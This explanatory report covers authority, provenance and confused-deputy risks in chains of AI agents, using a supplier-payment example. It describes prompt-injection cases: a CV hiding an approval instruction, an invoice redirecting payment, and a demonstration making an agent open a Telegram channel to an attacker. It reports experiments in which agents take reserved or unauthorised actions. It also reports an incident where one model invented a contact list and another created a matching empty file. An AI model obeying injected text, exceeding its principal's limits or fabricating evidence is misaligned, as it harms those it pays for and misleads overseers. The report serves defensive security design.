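# Trust, instruction provenance and authority in chains of AI agents, services and vendors

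## What authority is, and why a trusted source does not supply it

An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to take actions through tools. A tool is a function the agent can call to read or change something outside itself, such as a mailbox, a database or a bank account. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent's work as a loop. The model reads its context, picks an action and receives an observation, which is added to the context before the model picks again. The context holds the user's request, the agent's stored memory and any text the tools have returned, so the user's words and text from a stranger's web page end up in the same model input.

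An agent's principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts and whose instructions it should follow. In the simplest arrangement, one person talks to one agent, but larger tasks often involve an orchestrator, an agent that splits a task and gives parts of it to other agents, some of which may belong to other companies. Each handover of an instruction, a result or a credential from one party to the next is a hop, and several hops make a chain. Chains are easy to assemble with Anthropic's MCP (Model Context Protocol), which links agents to tools and data, and Google's A2A (Agent2Agent), which links agents to one another. In an article for the technology publisher O'Reilly, a developer who is promoting his own delegation protocol objects that both connect agents without settling who permitted what.

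Suppose a finance manager at a manufacturing company tells an orchestrator to pay this month's invoices from approved suppliers, up to $10,000 each, to the bank accounts on file. The orchestrator sends the invoices to a reading agent run by a software vendor, then sends the results to a payment agent, which holds the credential for the bank's payment service. One invoice, for $8,400, contains a request for payment to a new account. The payment agent then receives a genuine instruction from the company's orchestrator to pay the $8,400 to that account. Should the payment agent make the payment?

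The answer turns on authority: the entitlement to have a particular action done, within limits of scope, amount, purpose and time. Authorisation is the decision that someone's authority covers a particular action, and delegation means giving another party part of one's own authority. (Lawyers also speak of apparent authority, which can bind a company to what outsiders reasonably believed it had allowed.)

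### Four questions inside the word "trust"

When someone says that an instruction came from a trusted source, they may be answering any of these:

- Who sent it?
- Has anyone altered it on the way?
- Is the sender reliable, meaning honest, competent and usually right?
- Is the sender entitled to have this action done?

Authentication shows who sent a message, and a digital signature also shows whether anyone changed it, as long as the signing key is safe. A sender's track record gives some idea of their reliability. The sender's right to give an instruction must come from something else, such as a payment policy, a contract, or a grant from someone with the authority to make it.

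The supplier example shows how much trustworthiness and authority can differ. Suppose the invoice really is from the supplier, nobody has altered it, and the supplier has billed honestly for twenty years. The supplier still can't authorize a payment from the manufacturer's account. Someone at the manufacturer has to approve it. Now suppose the finance manager is careless and approves the wrong invoice about once a month. She still has the authority to approve payments up to $10,000.

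Blaze, Feigenbaum and Lacy (1996), in *Decentralized Trust Management*, found the same confusion in the certificates then coming into use on the internet. A certificate ties a name to a cryptographic key, which settles "who is the holder of this public key?" But a program that receives a signed request has to determine "can we trust this public key for this purpose?" With certificates, each application has to look up what the named person may do and then decide. Blaze, Feigenbaum and Lacy built a system that attached permitted actions to the key itself. A company could state that one key may sign purchase orders up to $500 alone, and up to $5,000 if another authorised key countersigns. The program can then decide whether to accept an order without the approvers' names or ranks.

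They also noted that trust is not transitive. If A trusts B to vouch for people, and B trusts C, that doesn't establish how far A should trust C. In a chain of agents, A can easily extend its trust in B to C, because C's words arrive in B's messages.

### The compiler and the billing file

The classic case of a system that gets everything right except entitlement predates AI agents by decades. Norm Hardy told it in *The Confused Deputy* (1988) as a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

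Tymshare kept a compiler in a directory called SYSX. Customers who ran the compiler could name a file to receive optional debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics on which language features people used, in a SYSX file called STAT. To allow this, the staff gave it a "home files license", which let it write to files in its own directory. That directory also held the company's billing records, in a file called BILL. One customer learned the file's name and gave it to the compiler as the destination for the debugging output. The compiler tried to open BILL for writing, and the operating system allowed this because the compiler had a license for SYSX. The debugging output overwrote the billing records.

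The billing records would have been lost even if the system had made every identity check. It could have confirmed that the customer was who they claimed to be, that the compiler was the genuine copy, and that the file name reached the operating system exactly as the customer typed it. The compiler was also reliable, since Hardy insists that its output code was correct when the programmers wrote it. The operating system did check a permission, and the compiler held that permission. But no one checked whether this customer was entitled to have that file overwritten.

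Hardy called the compiler a "confused deputy", a term still used for a program that uses its own legitimate authority for someone who was not entitled to have that action done. He traced the problem to the compiler's two sources of permission, the license from Tymshare and the customer's access rights. The compiler had no way to specify which one to use for a given write.

He explains why the obvious repairs fail. The compiler could refuse to write output to other directories, but customers had good reasons to send it there. It could refuse to write output to SYSX, but that directory's name did not exist when the programmers wrote the output code, and someone with proper access might want output there. Refusing only the file BILL would leave other sensitive files in SYSX exposed. Tymshare did add a system call that let a program choose which of its two permissions to use, but some applications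 soon needed more than two.

Hardy's preferred repair was the capability, an unforgeable reference that both picks out a resource and permits its use. Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003), in *Capability Myths Demolished*, explain why that helps. In a system built on access lists, anybody can utter the name of a file, and the permission to use the file is stored somewhere else. The name can therefore come from one person and the permission from another, which is exactly what happened at Tymshare. With capabilities the customer would have had to hand over a writable reference to BILL, and he had none to hand over. (They use "authority" for the mere ability to access a resource. In that sense the compiler had authority over BILL. What the customer lacked was the entitlement.)

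AI agents make this problem worse. Hardy's compiler had separate code for the statistics and the debugging output, so a programmer could give each a different permission. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, points out that a language model has no built-in division between instructions and data. It predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far. Prompt injection exploits this by placing instructions in content an agent reads, so that it does something its principal did not ask for. David C's example is a CV with a hidden instruction for a recruiting system to approve the candidate for interview. He calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies, and thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully remove the weakness.

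### Why no fact about the source is enough

An approval rule that depends only on the source of a request must give the same answer to every request from that source. But the finance manager may approve an $8,400 invoice and not a $40,000 one. She may pay an approved supplier but, let us say, may not add a supplier to the list. After she moves to another department, she may not approve anything. The rule must therefore give the wrong answer in some of these cases, however trustworthy the source or strong the authentication.

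Siu and colleagues take much the same view. They treat security as a relation between an action and its context, so the same command can be legitimate in one setting and an attack in another. An authenticated source for the instruction is one of the four conditions they set. The others are that the agent's overall course serves a permitted objective, that each single action serves it too, and that information flows only where permissions allow.

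Their formula also shows how easily a definition can omit entitlement. It lets an agent follow an unauthenticated source whenever the resulting action serves the user's task. This is sensible, since an agent cooking from a website's recipe should set the oven to 350°F because the recipe gives that temperature. But the formula separately requires every action to serve the task, so any action that meets that requirement automatically meets the condition on the source. As a result, the formula misclassifies one of their own examples, in which a recipe page tells a shopping agent which stored payment method to use. They count this as a violation because only the user should choose how to pay, but the formula allows it because, by their own account, the purchase serves the task. The formula has no term for how much the user left the page to decide.

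A request from a trusted source may still be unauthorized, for three reasons. The first is that the source may only be relaying it. *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a $100 expense reimbursement to separate the right to deliver a message, the right to sign an approval, and the ability to request the payment. An agent may properly carry a signed approval that it could never have signed. The orchestrator in the supplier case is also a relay. Its message is genuine, but the part about the new account comes from the invoice. *IH-Benchmark* (2026), a test of how models handle conflicting instructions, draws a useful distinction between two kinds of tool output. A document that claims to contain an authoritative decision gains no authority by arriving in a tool's response, but an authenticated permission checker does have authority if a higher-ranking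 policy has already instructed the agent to obey it.

Someone may also have compromised the source. A thief with the finance manager's signing key can produce perfect signatures. Requiring more signers makes this attack harder. Zhu and colleagues measure how much harder by the size of the smallest group of signers whose joint approval the policy accepts, which they call the authority cut. It is one under a single-signer rule and two when any two of three people must sign. An attacker who has compromised fewer signers than the authority cut cannot build a valid proof of a false claim, provided that each signer controls a separate key and honest signers refuse to sign false claims. An attacker who has compromised every signer in such a group can build a proof of a false claim that is valid in every respect.

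In the remaining failure, which requires no thief or relay, the source has real authority, but for something other than what it requests. Siu and colleagues give the example of a properly logged-in employee who asks an agent for everyone's salaries. The employee has no right to see the personnel database, but the agent can read it for its administrative work. If the agent provides the salaries, it repeats the compiler's mistake, even though authentication worked correctly.

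Models themselves can give credentials too much weight. In one experiment on 24 synthetic tasks, Zhu and colleagues compared unsigned claims with claims that carried an authenticated delegation. When the claimed approval was false, the delegation raised the rate at which Claude Sonnet 5 chose the protected action by 33 to 42 percentage points, and the rate for Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super by 33 to 38. The rates rose about as much when the approval was true. The models could hardly have told the cases apart, because the visible text was identical in both, so the test measures how strongly a credential can push a model to act on a claim it cannot check. In a second experiment, with different tasks, a bare mark of verified identity did not raise the rate for any of the three models tested. Claude stayed at 0% and Llama 4 Maverick at 98.3%, while Nemotron fell from 50% to 0%.

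### Authority to cause an action

Even a rule that checks the source and the action together can go wrong. Suppose the payment agent sends $8,400 to the supplier because the manager asked, and a week later does it again because a sentence in a forwarded email asked for it. The agent, credential, amount and payee are the same both times, and only the cause differs. *Proof-of-Continuity* (Gallo, 2026) states a theorem that any rule that ignores the causal history of a request must treat two uses of a permission the same way if they differ only in that history, though one may be legitimate and the other a case of a confused deputy.

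His alternative is to follow authority along the chain. Each step *i* carries a set *C<sub>i</sub>* of permitted pairs, an operation and the resource it applies to. A step is valid on two conditions. There must be evidence that the previous step caused it, and its set may contain nothing that the previous set lacked:

*C<sub>i+1</sub>* ⊆ *C<sub>i</sub>*

It follows that *C<sub>n</sub>* ⊆ *C<sub>0</sub>*, so the last step can do only what the first allowed. Gallo calls authority *origin-bounded* when the grant at hop 0 already included every privilege a system can exercise at hop *n*. If a request starts with permission only to convert a file, no later service in that chain may write to the file, whatever permissions of its own that service holds.

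This would forbid much useful delegation if the starting set recorded only what the requester can do directly. A customer who pays through a payment gateway, for example, has no power to move money between banks, so the gateway would have to refuse. Gallo therefore has the starting set record *authority to cause*, which is what the requester is entitled to bring about, whoever performs it. The gateway may move the money because the customer was entitled to cause that payment. Likewise, the finance manager can cause a payment of $8,400 to the account on file even if she has no credential for the bank. She never authorised a payment to the account that appeared in the invoice.

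Under this definition, the compiler in Hardy's story acts on Tymshare's behalf when it writes its statistics, so the customer's rights are irrelevant. When it writes debugging output to a file the customer is allowed to change, it does something the customer was entitled to cause. Overwriting BILL fits neither case, because the customer chose the file but was not entitled to have it changed.

The paper is useful mainly for its definitions. Gallo assumes that nobody can forge the evidence linking one step to the next, and does not settle how to produce that evidence. He also concedes that an AI agent influenced by an injected instruction might treat an action that a request caused as its own housekeeping, and so escape the limits on the request. Something other than the agent has to decide which actions a request caused and which are housekeeping.

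The manager speaks of paying an invoice, but the bank's service works in debits and credits, so somebody also has to write the rule that translates one into the other. Gallo takes that rule as given. If it is too permissive, a payment can exceed what the manager allowed even when every step satisfies Gallo's conditions.

### Where trusting the source works

People who run real systems can reasonably object that trust in a source is easy to check and usually right. Offices have always relied on it, and a bookkeeper who demanded proof of entitlement for every instruction would soon be dismissed. Some instructions from a trusted source also plainly carry authority. When the finance manager tells her own agent to pay an invoice, it is hard to see whose further permission the agent should wait for.

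The O'Reilly article presents the shortcut as close to good design. A payer asks a bookkeeper agent for a payment, and the bookkeeper asks a banking agent to execute it. Only the banking agent needs the power to move money, and it only needs to know that the request came from an authorised bookkeeper. Gallo grants that systems that check only credentials often work, but he credits the perimeter around them. Inside one company's network, where few parties can send anything and each has a narrow job, knowing who sent a request tells you most of what you need to know about why they sent it.

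Stricter checks can also stop agents from taking legitimate actions. In another experiment by Zhu and colleagues, which required two of three signers, Claude Sonnet 5 went ahead with only 0.8% of the justified protected actions. In a separate test of signing rules, Llama 4 Maverick completed all the justified actions, though the researchers had picked it for that test partly because it behaved as expected in a pilot. It's therefore unclear how common the problem is in general, but a company that adds approvals should expect some legitimate payments to stall.

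The objection is right about a principal's direct instruction, on two conditions. First, the instruction has to stay within the principal's own limits. The manager's word is enough for $8,400 to an approved supplier, but not for $40,000. Second, the instruction has to arrive on a channel that only the principal can use. AI agents differ from offices here, because anyone who can get text into a model's context can label it "message from the finance manager", so the label isn't enough. Leong (2026), in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, argues that labels inside a shared context cannot be enforced as a boundary. He tested file-deletion tasks on ten model endpoints, and all ten carried out a casual request that gave a reason but claimed no authority. He picked the endpoints by availability, so the results are weak evidence about the market as a whole, but they still count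 against leaving the decision to the model. A login session that passes the manager's approval straight to the payment check, without going through the model's text, meets the second condition.

Outside those conditions, the shortcut becomes less reliable for two reasons. First, every hop adds a party whose mistakes the next party inherits. The banking agent can confirm that the bookkeeper is authorised without knowing that the bookkeeper has just read a doctored invoice. Second, the sender's good record comes from ordinary traffic, while an attacker looks for a request that will pass because its sender is trusted. Thousands of honest invoices are therefore weak evidence about one written to exploit that record.

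Provenance, the record of where a piece of content came from and what it passed through, is still necessary. Before a system checks a request against what the finance manager may approve, it has to establish that the request started with her. Gallo wants identity for this purpose, and for audit and accountability afterwards. Provenance also distinguishes what a principal wrote from what an agent passed along, and a system can use it to decide when to remove permissions. David C recommends a rule that came out of an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. An agent reading the supplier's invoice could then submit a bill, as the supplier can, but could not move money or change the account on file. The agent could apply this rule only if it could tell that the text came from the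 supplier.

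## Mapping a chain: who may have which action done

To check a request against its principal's limits, somebody has to know who the principal is and what happened to the limits on the way. When a chain has two or three hops inside one company, the people who built it can often keep this in their heads. Once a vendor's agent joins, it is safer to write the chain down. The method starts from the actions and works backwards:

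1. List every action with an effect outside the system, meaning that it changes something, or discloses something, beyond the agents themselves.
2. Trace each action back, hop by hop, to a principal.
3. For each hop, record the sender, the channel, the authority passed on, the credential used and the organisation responsible.
4. Mark every hop where any of these entries is blank.

The list should include some actions that look harmless. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, counts reading data as an action that needs authorisation, just like writing it. Sending an invoice to a vendor's agent belongs on the list because it discloses the invoice. *The Principal Hierarchy Problem*, a personal blog post on tianpan.co, sensibly recommends working from what the credentials technically permit rather than from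 the prompts. If a company tells its payment agent only to pay invoices, but the agent's credential can also cancel direct debits, cancelling direct debits goes on the list.

The trace should end at a person's entitlement to have the action done. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) sets the demanding standard that every hop's authority be cryptographically traceable to a human grant. But somebody still has to check what the grant was for. Someone at the company gave the payment agent its access to the bank, so the credential has a human grant behind it, but that grant doesn't show that anyone wanted this particular payment.

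The authority entry needs the most detail. According to the tianpan.co post, a receiving agent that isn't told otherwise tends to assume that it may use the same data as the agent above it, take the same kinds of action, and keep its permissions for as long as the task lasts. The entry should therefore state which data the authority covers, which actions it allows and when it ends. It also helps to name a person as well as the responsible organisation. Singapore's framework for AI agents links each agent's identity to an accountable human, according to Inside Privacy's *Singapore Issues Governance and Security Guidance for Agentic AI*.

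An invoice passes on no authority, so its entry in the map should be "none" rather than blank. A blank means that nobody knows the answer or nobody has decided it.

### The supplier payment in full

In this version of the supplier payment example, a clerk replaces the finance manager. The clerk may order payments of up to €5,000 each to approved suppliers. She asks the orchestrator to pay this week's invoices, up to a total of €12,000. As before, the orchestrator gets a summary of each invoice from the vendor's reading agent and then instructs the payment agent. The payment agent's bank credential allows payments of up to €100,000 a day because the agent serves the whole finance department. The company's payee record lists the approved suppliers and their bank accounts. A controller, senior to the clerk, may approve payments of up to €25,000.

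One of the week's invoices asks for €9,400, payable to a new bank account. The invoice is authentic and the supplier is real.

| From → to | Channel | Authority passed on | Credential | Organisation responsible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk → orchestrator | Logged-in session | Pay this week's invoices from approved suppliers, up to €5,000 each and €12,000 in all | Clerk's login | Manufacturer |
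| Supplier → orchestrator | Invoice by email | None (a claim for €9,400) | None | Supplier |
| Orchestrator → reading agent | Vendor's service | Read and summarise the invoices | Service key | Manufacturer |
| Reading agent → orchestrator | Text summary | None | Vendor's key | **Blank** |
| Orchestrator → payment agent | Text message | **Blank** | Internal key | Manufacturer |
| Payment agent → bank | Bank's payment service | **Blank** | Good for €100,000 a day | Manufacturer |

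The orchestrator's message to the payment agent gives an amount and an account, but none of the clerk's limits. The payment agent can't pass on limits it never received, so the next hop is also blank. The only limit left at the bank is the one on the credential. The remaining blank exists because nobody has settled whether the vendor or the manufacturer is responsible for a wrong summary.

### Working out what the clerk's authority covers

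The calculation should include only the hops that pass on authority. Surapani and colleagues therefore use separate diagrams for authority and content. The first records who holds authority and who passed it to whom, and the second records where content came from and where it can flow. The authority to pay runs from the clerk to the orchestrator, then to the payment agent and the bank. The reading agent has no authority to pay anyone, so including it would reduce the limit to zero for every invoice. It belongs in the content diagram, along with the supplier.

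Gallo's rule that no step may add to the authority of the one before can also be written for a whole path. *Agent-ZTA* (2026), a proposed security model for delegation among agents, limits the authority *D* at the end of the path to what the scopes *C* of all the hops have in common:

*D* ⊆ *C*<sub>1</sub> ∩ *C*<sub>2</sub> ∩ … ∩ *C*<sub>k</sub>

For amounts, the overlap is the smallest limit. For payees, it is the accounts that every scope allows. If the company has paid nothing yet this week, the calculation is:

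Largest single payment = min(€5,000, €12,000, €100,000) = €5,000

Permitted accounts = accounts on file for approved suppliers ∩ accounts the bank can pay = accounts on file for approved suppliers

The invoice is for €9,400, which is €4,400 too much, and the new account isn't on file, so it fails on both counts. The credential would still let the payment through, since €9,400 is under €100,000 and the bank can pay the new account. According to TechInformed, the cybersecurity agencies of five countries warn that agents with too many privileges can amplify a single compromise. An attacker who took over this payment agent could move €100,000 a day, more than eight times what the clerk asked for.

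The manufacturer may well owe the €9,400, and the supplier may say that its bank details have changed, but these are only claims and do not change the payee record.

Fixing only the amount would not help. Suppose the orchestrator splits the bill into two payments of €4,700, each below €5,000 and together below €12,000. If both went to the account on file, they would satisfy every limit in the table, although the company presumably meant to stop a clerk from settling a €9,400 bill. The company should therefore specify in the table whether the €5,000 limit applies per payment or per invoice. Surapani and colleagues count limits on the combined effect of many actions among the main unresolved gaps in authorising agents.

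The controller can approve the amount, because €9,400 is below the controller's €25,000 limit. This approval starts a separate path from a different principal and doesn't change the clerk's limit. But authority to approve payments up to a certain size doesn't by itself include authority to change bank details. Changing the payee record has an outside effect, so it needs its own trace, and so far that trace doesn't lead to a principal. The company has to name one before anybody can properly pay the new account.

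The calculation uses the limits of this request, which may be narrower than the clerk's own. Suppose the other invoices came to €14,000, each for less than €5,000. The clerk could have asked the agent to pay them all, but she capped the request at €12,000, so an agent that pays the full €14,000 exceeds its authority. The definition of a confused deputy in *Beyond Proof of Possession* (2026) covers this case, in which a program uses a power that its principal holds but deliberately left out of the request.

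The result can also change over time. *Agent-ZTA* treats the overlap as an outer bound, and what an agent may do at a given moment as a separate question. If the company withdraws the clerk's payment rights on Tuesday, the bank credential will still work on Wednesday, but nobody may use it for her request.

### When no single party sees the whole chain

Whoever drew the table could see the clerk's limits next to the bank credential. The parties in the chain see much less. The vendor has the invoices, the bank has a series of debits, and the payment agent has a message with an amount and an account.

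Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, offer a framework for chains like this. They wrote it at the Gradient Institute for Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, which released it in August 2026 as the first publication of the Australian AI Safety Institute. The framework sorts deployments into three tiers, according to the minimum governance that any two interacting agents share:

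- Under *singular governance*, one organisation governs every agent.
- Under *federated governance*, several organisations accept common rules, as sellers on a marketplace do.
- In *open environments*, agents deal with parties that may share no rules with them at all.

The tier affects who can fix a problem. An organisation that runs the whole system can change any part of it. Under federated governance, each organisation controls only its own agents, so other fixes have to come from the shared agreement or infrastructure. In open environments, some fixes depend on institutions that don't exist yet.

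The supplier payment is easy to put in the wrong tier. Reid and colleagues say that when a vendor runs an agent for an organisation, the two jointly deploy one agent, so using the vendor's reading agent could still count as singular governance. They also warn that a supplier or customer who uses an agent adds an independently governed one to the system. An invoice written by the supplier's agent could therefore move the chain into another tier without anyone at the manufacturer noticing. Listing the vendor as a separate organisation on the map is safer whichever tier applies, because a contract may give the manufacturer control over how the vendor runs the reading agent but no access to the vendor's logs.

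For each tier, the framework lists *risk factors*, which are conditions that make a failure more likely but are not failures themselves. Each entry specifies when the condition applies and which failures it can lead to, so a reviewer can check each hop on the map for these conditions.

The relevant factor at the hop from the orchestrator to the payment agent is *inter-agent delegation*. It applies whenever agents can give each other work and nobody rechecks at each step that the principal authorized it. Reid and colleagues link it to the confused deputy problem, because receiving agents tend to assume that someone has approved the request.

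*Natural-language handoffs*, in which agents pass each other free text, apply at the same hop. In the framework's example, a contractor asks a company chatbot for a trip to Sydney, and the chatbot forwards the request to a booking agent as a sentence. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive leaving from head office and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. If the request had come as a form, the agent would have seen that the airport and cabin-class fields were empty, and asked. In the payment chain, a form with a field for the clerk's limit would likewise show that the limit was missing.

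Forms help less between companies because of *semantic divergence*, where two organisations use the same word differently. Reid and colleagues give the field "authorised" as an example. The vendor's agent might mark an invoice "approved" because it matches a purchase order, and the payment agent might read that as approval to pay. The manufacturer can't settle the meaning alone, so somebody has to define it in the agreement with the vendor.

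*Cross-organisational opacity* means that each company's logs, identity records and monitoring stay within that company. To find out how the new account got into the payment instruction, the manufacturer needs the vendor's records. *Cross-boundary irreversibility* means that the manufacturer can't reverse the payment by itself once the money has left, which makes a delay in getting those records more harmful. The framework illustrates this with a buyer who authorises an agent to spend $20,000 on servers, then realises the limit should have been $10,000 and lowers it during the negotiations. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it closes the deal for more than the new limit. The buyer then has to rely on the marketplace's dispute process.

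The framework also helps with the organisation column. Reid and colleagues describe how an investigator can identify the agent at fault and still not find an accountable principal, because the agent may act through a shared account or serve many people without recording whose task it is doing. The payment agent serves a whole department, so both are possible here.

The most useful result is a list of hops where a risk factor applies and nobody in the chain can apply the remedy. The list won't be complete, since Reid and colleagues describe their selection as salient rather than exhaustive. They also found that companies still rarely deliberately connect agents to each other, so their account of the wider tiers relies more on simulations and analogies than on experience with working systems.

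### What a map cannot show

A map shows the planned routes, but agents can add others while they run. Reid and colleagues describe a demonstration in which the security firm Zenity Labs used prompt injection to make an agent built on the open-source OpenClaw software create a new chat connection. The agent then accepted messages from an attacker's bot over Telegram. In the supplier payment, an invoice might contain a link to a "payment portal". If the agent that reads the invoice follows the link, the chain gains a hop that has no entries in the map.

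Agents in a chain can be linked through shared storage, without any message between them. In mid-2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a 93-person contact list while organising an event with other agents in the AI Village, a public experiment. Claude Sonnet looked for the list and created an empty file with a matching name. Other agents took the file as proof that the list existed, and four of them spent four days searching for it. A map of messages alone would have missed the shared folder, so a chain's map should also include any storage that more than one agent can write to.

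Even a complete map of routes does not show how much information about a document's origin remains in a summary of it, or whether agents keep running after their supervisor has stopped. Reid and colleagues acknowledge that even the boundary of such a system is hard to define, since its agents and links may change during use.

One remedy is for the manufacturer to enforce the map by letting each agent connect only to the services listed for it. The link to the "payment portal" will then fail, and the failure will show up in a log. The restriction also makes the agents less flexible, since they can't fetch an invoice that an honest supplier has posted on a new website.

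## How authority is lost or laundered as instructions are passed on

A chain of agents can pass messages only along its planned routes and still make a payment that nobody authorised, because the agents rewrite what they pass on. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks*, point out that one agent's output may become another's instruction, memory or basis for payment. Each time an agent rewrites a message, it can leave out a limit, the withdrawal of a permission or the origin of a claim.

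In authority laundering, content or a request without authority comes to look authorised after passing through trusted parties. An attacker can cause this by planting content whose origin will be lost as it is passed on. It can also happen when nobody lies. For example, a supplier may really have a new bank account, and every agent may pass on the details in good faith.

Researchers use the word "laundering" differently. *When Memory Becomes Authority* (Zhan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) calls the unintentional loss of authority "authority collapse" and reserves "laundering" for its deliberate exploitation. *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol, 2026) uses "laundering" even though its tests contain no attacker. Anyone choosing a remedy needs to know whether the loss is unintentional or deliberately exploited, because a filter that looks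 for malicious text can't help when there isn't any.

The experiments below were all reported in preprints and used tasks the researchers constructed, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often agents fail in ordinary use.

### A summary drops the origin of a request

In the supplier payment, the loss takes four steps:

1. The €9,400 invoice asks for payment to a new account.
2. The reading agent summarises it as an amount, a due date and an account number, without mentioning that the account number came from the invoice.
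3. The orchestrator copies the account number into its instruction.
4. The payment agent sees an order from the company's own orchestrator to pay that account.

A message that contains an account, an amount or an approval, but doesn't show who supplied it, is a sign that provenance has been lost. A direct test is to give the reading agent the same account number twice, once from the company's payee record and once from a stranger's letter. If the two summaries are the same, no later agent can tell which source the number came from.

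Zhan and colleagues ran a test of this kind on agent memory, meaning the notes an agent saves for later tasks. They wrote seven pairs of variants for each of 50 conversation histories, or 350 pairs in total. In one variant of each pair, the user states a fact directly, while in the other the same fact comes only from a source that can't authorise its later use, such as a third-party report or the assistant's own suggestion. They then had seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, write memories under seven sets of instructions, five of them adapted from existing memory software.

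In 48 of the 49 combinations, at least one claim from an unsuitable source became a memory that implied more authority than the source had. One case in 350 was enough for a combination to count, so this figure makes the problem look worse than it is. On average, the models upgraded 17.8% of these claims, kept 8.2% with their authority unchanged, and left out the other 74.0%, which was the main reason more claims did not gain authority. Of the claims they kept, about two thirds gained authority. When the researchers required the models to keep the claim, the upgrade rate under the simplest instructions rose from 21.6% to 55.8%.

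The researchers also tested what happens when an agent acts on such a memory. With the source removed, the models took the prohibited action in 50.3% of cases and the matching legitimate action in 49.4%. The similar rates show that the models acted without regard to where the fact came from, which they had no way to tell because the text was identical. Naming the source in the memory's text reduced prohibited actions only to 40.5%, so a better summary would help the payment agent less than one might hope.

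The 50.3% rate comes from memories the researchers supplied. In a full run, where Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote its own memories and often omitted the claim, the rate was 16.9%. The scoring policy was also strict, giving no tool result authority by itself. A company that trusts its own payee database would count some of those actions as legitimate.

### A restriction goes missing when work is handed down

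A handover can also drop restrictions the principal set. In *MasDrift*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 600 office tasks in which the user asks for some work and reserves certain actions for later approval. In one task, which resembles the supplier payment, the user wants pending vendor payments checked and a batch prepared, with nothing issued until the user approves it. The agents also have the tool that issues payments. A lead agent might restate the request as "process the vendor batch", and a worker that never saw the restriction might then issue the payments.

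These tasks involve no attacker. Across five models, a single agent took a reserved action in 0.4% of tasks, and agents working as equals did so in 0.7%. When supervisors split up the work and gave it to subordinates, the rate was 11.7% overall, ranging from 2.7% with one level of supervisors to 19.8% with three. A separate model read the record of each run to find where a restriction had weakened or vanished, and placed more than 70% of the losses at the first handover.

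For several models, the study's figures suggest that lost restrictions did not cause most of the unauthorised actions. With three levels of supervisors, agents running on Qwen3.7 Plus took reserved actions in 33.5% of tasks, while the judging model found a lost or weakened restriction in only 1.3%. For Gemini 3.1 Pro the figures were 23.0% and 1.0%. In a check against human labels, the judging model found 83% of the losses, so the ones it missed probably don't explain the gap. Most of these agents apparently received the restriction and broke it anyway. The deeper hierarchies also had more workers and more tool calls, so depth alone may not explain the rise.

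Better evidence that the loss itself does harm comes from a mixed team. When the small model GPT-5.4 Nano led workers of its own kind, the restriction went missing in under 3% of tasks, and the workers took reserved actions in an average of 9.4%. Xu and colleagues then put the much stronger GPT-5.6 Sol in charge of the same workers. Sol dropped or weakened the restriction in 38% to 68% of tasks, depending on the hierarchy, and the average rate of reserved actions rose to 24.9%. When Sol also did the workers' jobs, the restriction disappeared about as often, but the rate was only 1.0%. Sol as a worker mostly held back without being told to, and Nano didn't. (The pattern fails in the shallowest hierarchy, where the mixed team overstepped less than Nano did alone.)

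A company that tested only Sol would have seen almost no violations and could have missed the problem. To find it, an observer has to compare the principal's own words with the first message that passes the work on. If that message omits the clerk's €5,000 limit, the chain has a fault, even if no payment has gone wrong yet.

### A report of permission becomes permission

Suppose an agent's notes record that the controller approved a €9,400 payment to a supplier in March. In April, the agent reads the note as a standing approval. The note is accurate, but the controller approved only that one payment.

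Cerruti and colleagues give a case that develops over several updates:

1. An approver lets a buyer order lunches and coffee from a caterer, up to $6,000.
2. A later amendment limits the permission to lunches.
3. A record in the purchasing system, which has no power to grant anything, lists the caterer under lunches and reception refreshments.
4. The agent updates its memory and adds refreshments to the stored permission.
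5. The buyer asks for $6,000 of refreshments, and the agent places the order.

Their experiment separates writing a memory from using it. One model, the writer, reads an organisation's history and keeps notes on who may do what. Another, the executor, receives only those notes and a new request. A hidden ledger determines which requests the history authorises. The requests come in pairs that differ in one detail, such as the category of goods, so that one is authorised and the other isn't. Each of three fields (purchasing, cybersecurity and finance) had 32 to 64 pairs, and the researchers ran each condition three times with seven writers and two executors.

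When writers read the whole history at once, the executors took about 1% of the unauthorised actions. When writers saw the history in instalments and could consult only their previous notes, the rate rose to 14.9% with free-text notes and 27.7% with structured permission records. In finance, the structured records led to unauthorised action on 45.9% of the requests that should have failed. A record with fields for scope and amount evidently doesn't keep a permission accurate, although it does let somebody check it.

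The structured notes contained a false permission for up to 45.4% of unauthorised requests. When the notes contained a false permission, the executors acted on it in 99.0% of trials. When the researchers replaced the faulty notes with correct ones and changed nothing else, the unauthorised action happened once in 390 trials, which is strong evidence that the notes caused the failures. The 99.0% rate is less surprising than it looks, because the researchers had chosen executors that followed correct notes perfectly and gave them nothing else to go on, so the executors had no way to notice the error.

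False permissions arose in two ways. In purchasing and finance, writers mostly mistook a restatement of an old permission for a change in the rules. To isolate this effect, the researchers varied how often a history repeated a permission that the company had already replaced. With no repeats, 0.5% of unauthorised requests looked authorised in the notes. The rate rose to 17.5% with two repeats but was no higher with four (13.4%). In cybersecurity, the usual cause was a failed update. The writer tried to record a genuine change, but the new entry failed to save and the old permission stayed in force. Doubling the memory's capacity made these failures much rarer, which suggests that many of the entries were too long.

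The two causes leave different records. A misreading creates a record of a permission whose only sources are people or systems with no power to grant it, while a failed update leaves a permission on record after it has been withdrawn.

An agent's own logs can mislead it in the same way. When Cerruti and colleagues fed a one-line log of each decision back into the history, 171 new permission records cited nothing except those lines, compared with 4 when the added lines had no content. Unauthorised actions rose by less than three percentage points. Legitimate requests were affected more, and their success rate ended 14.3 points below the comparison group's.

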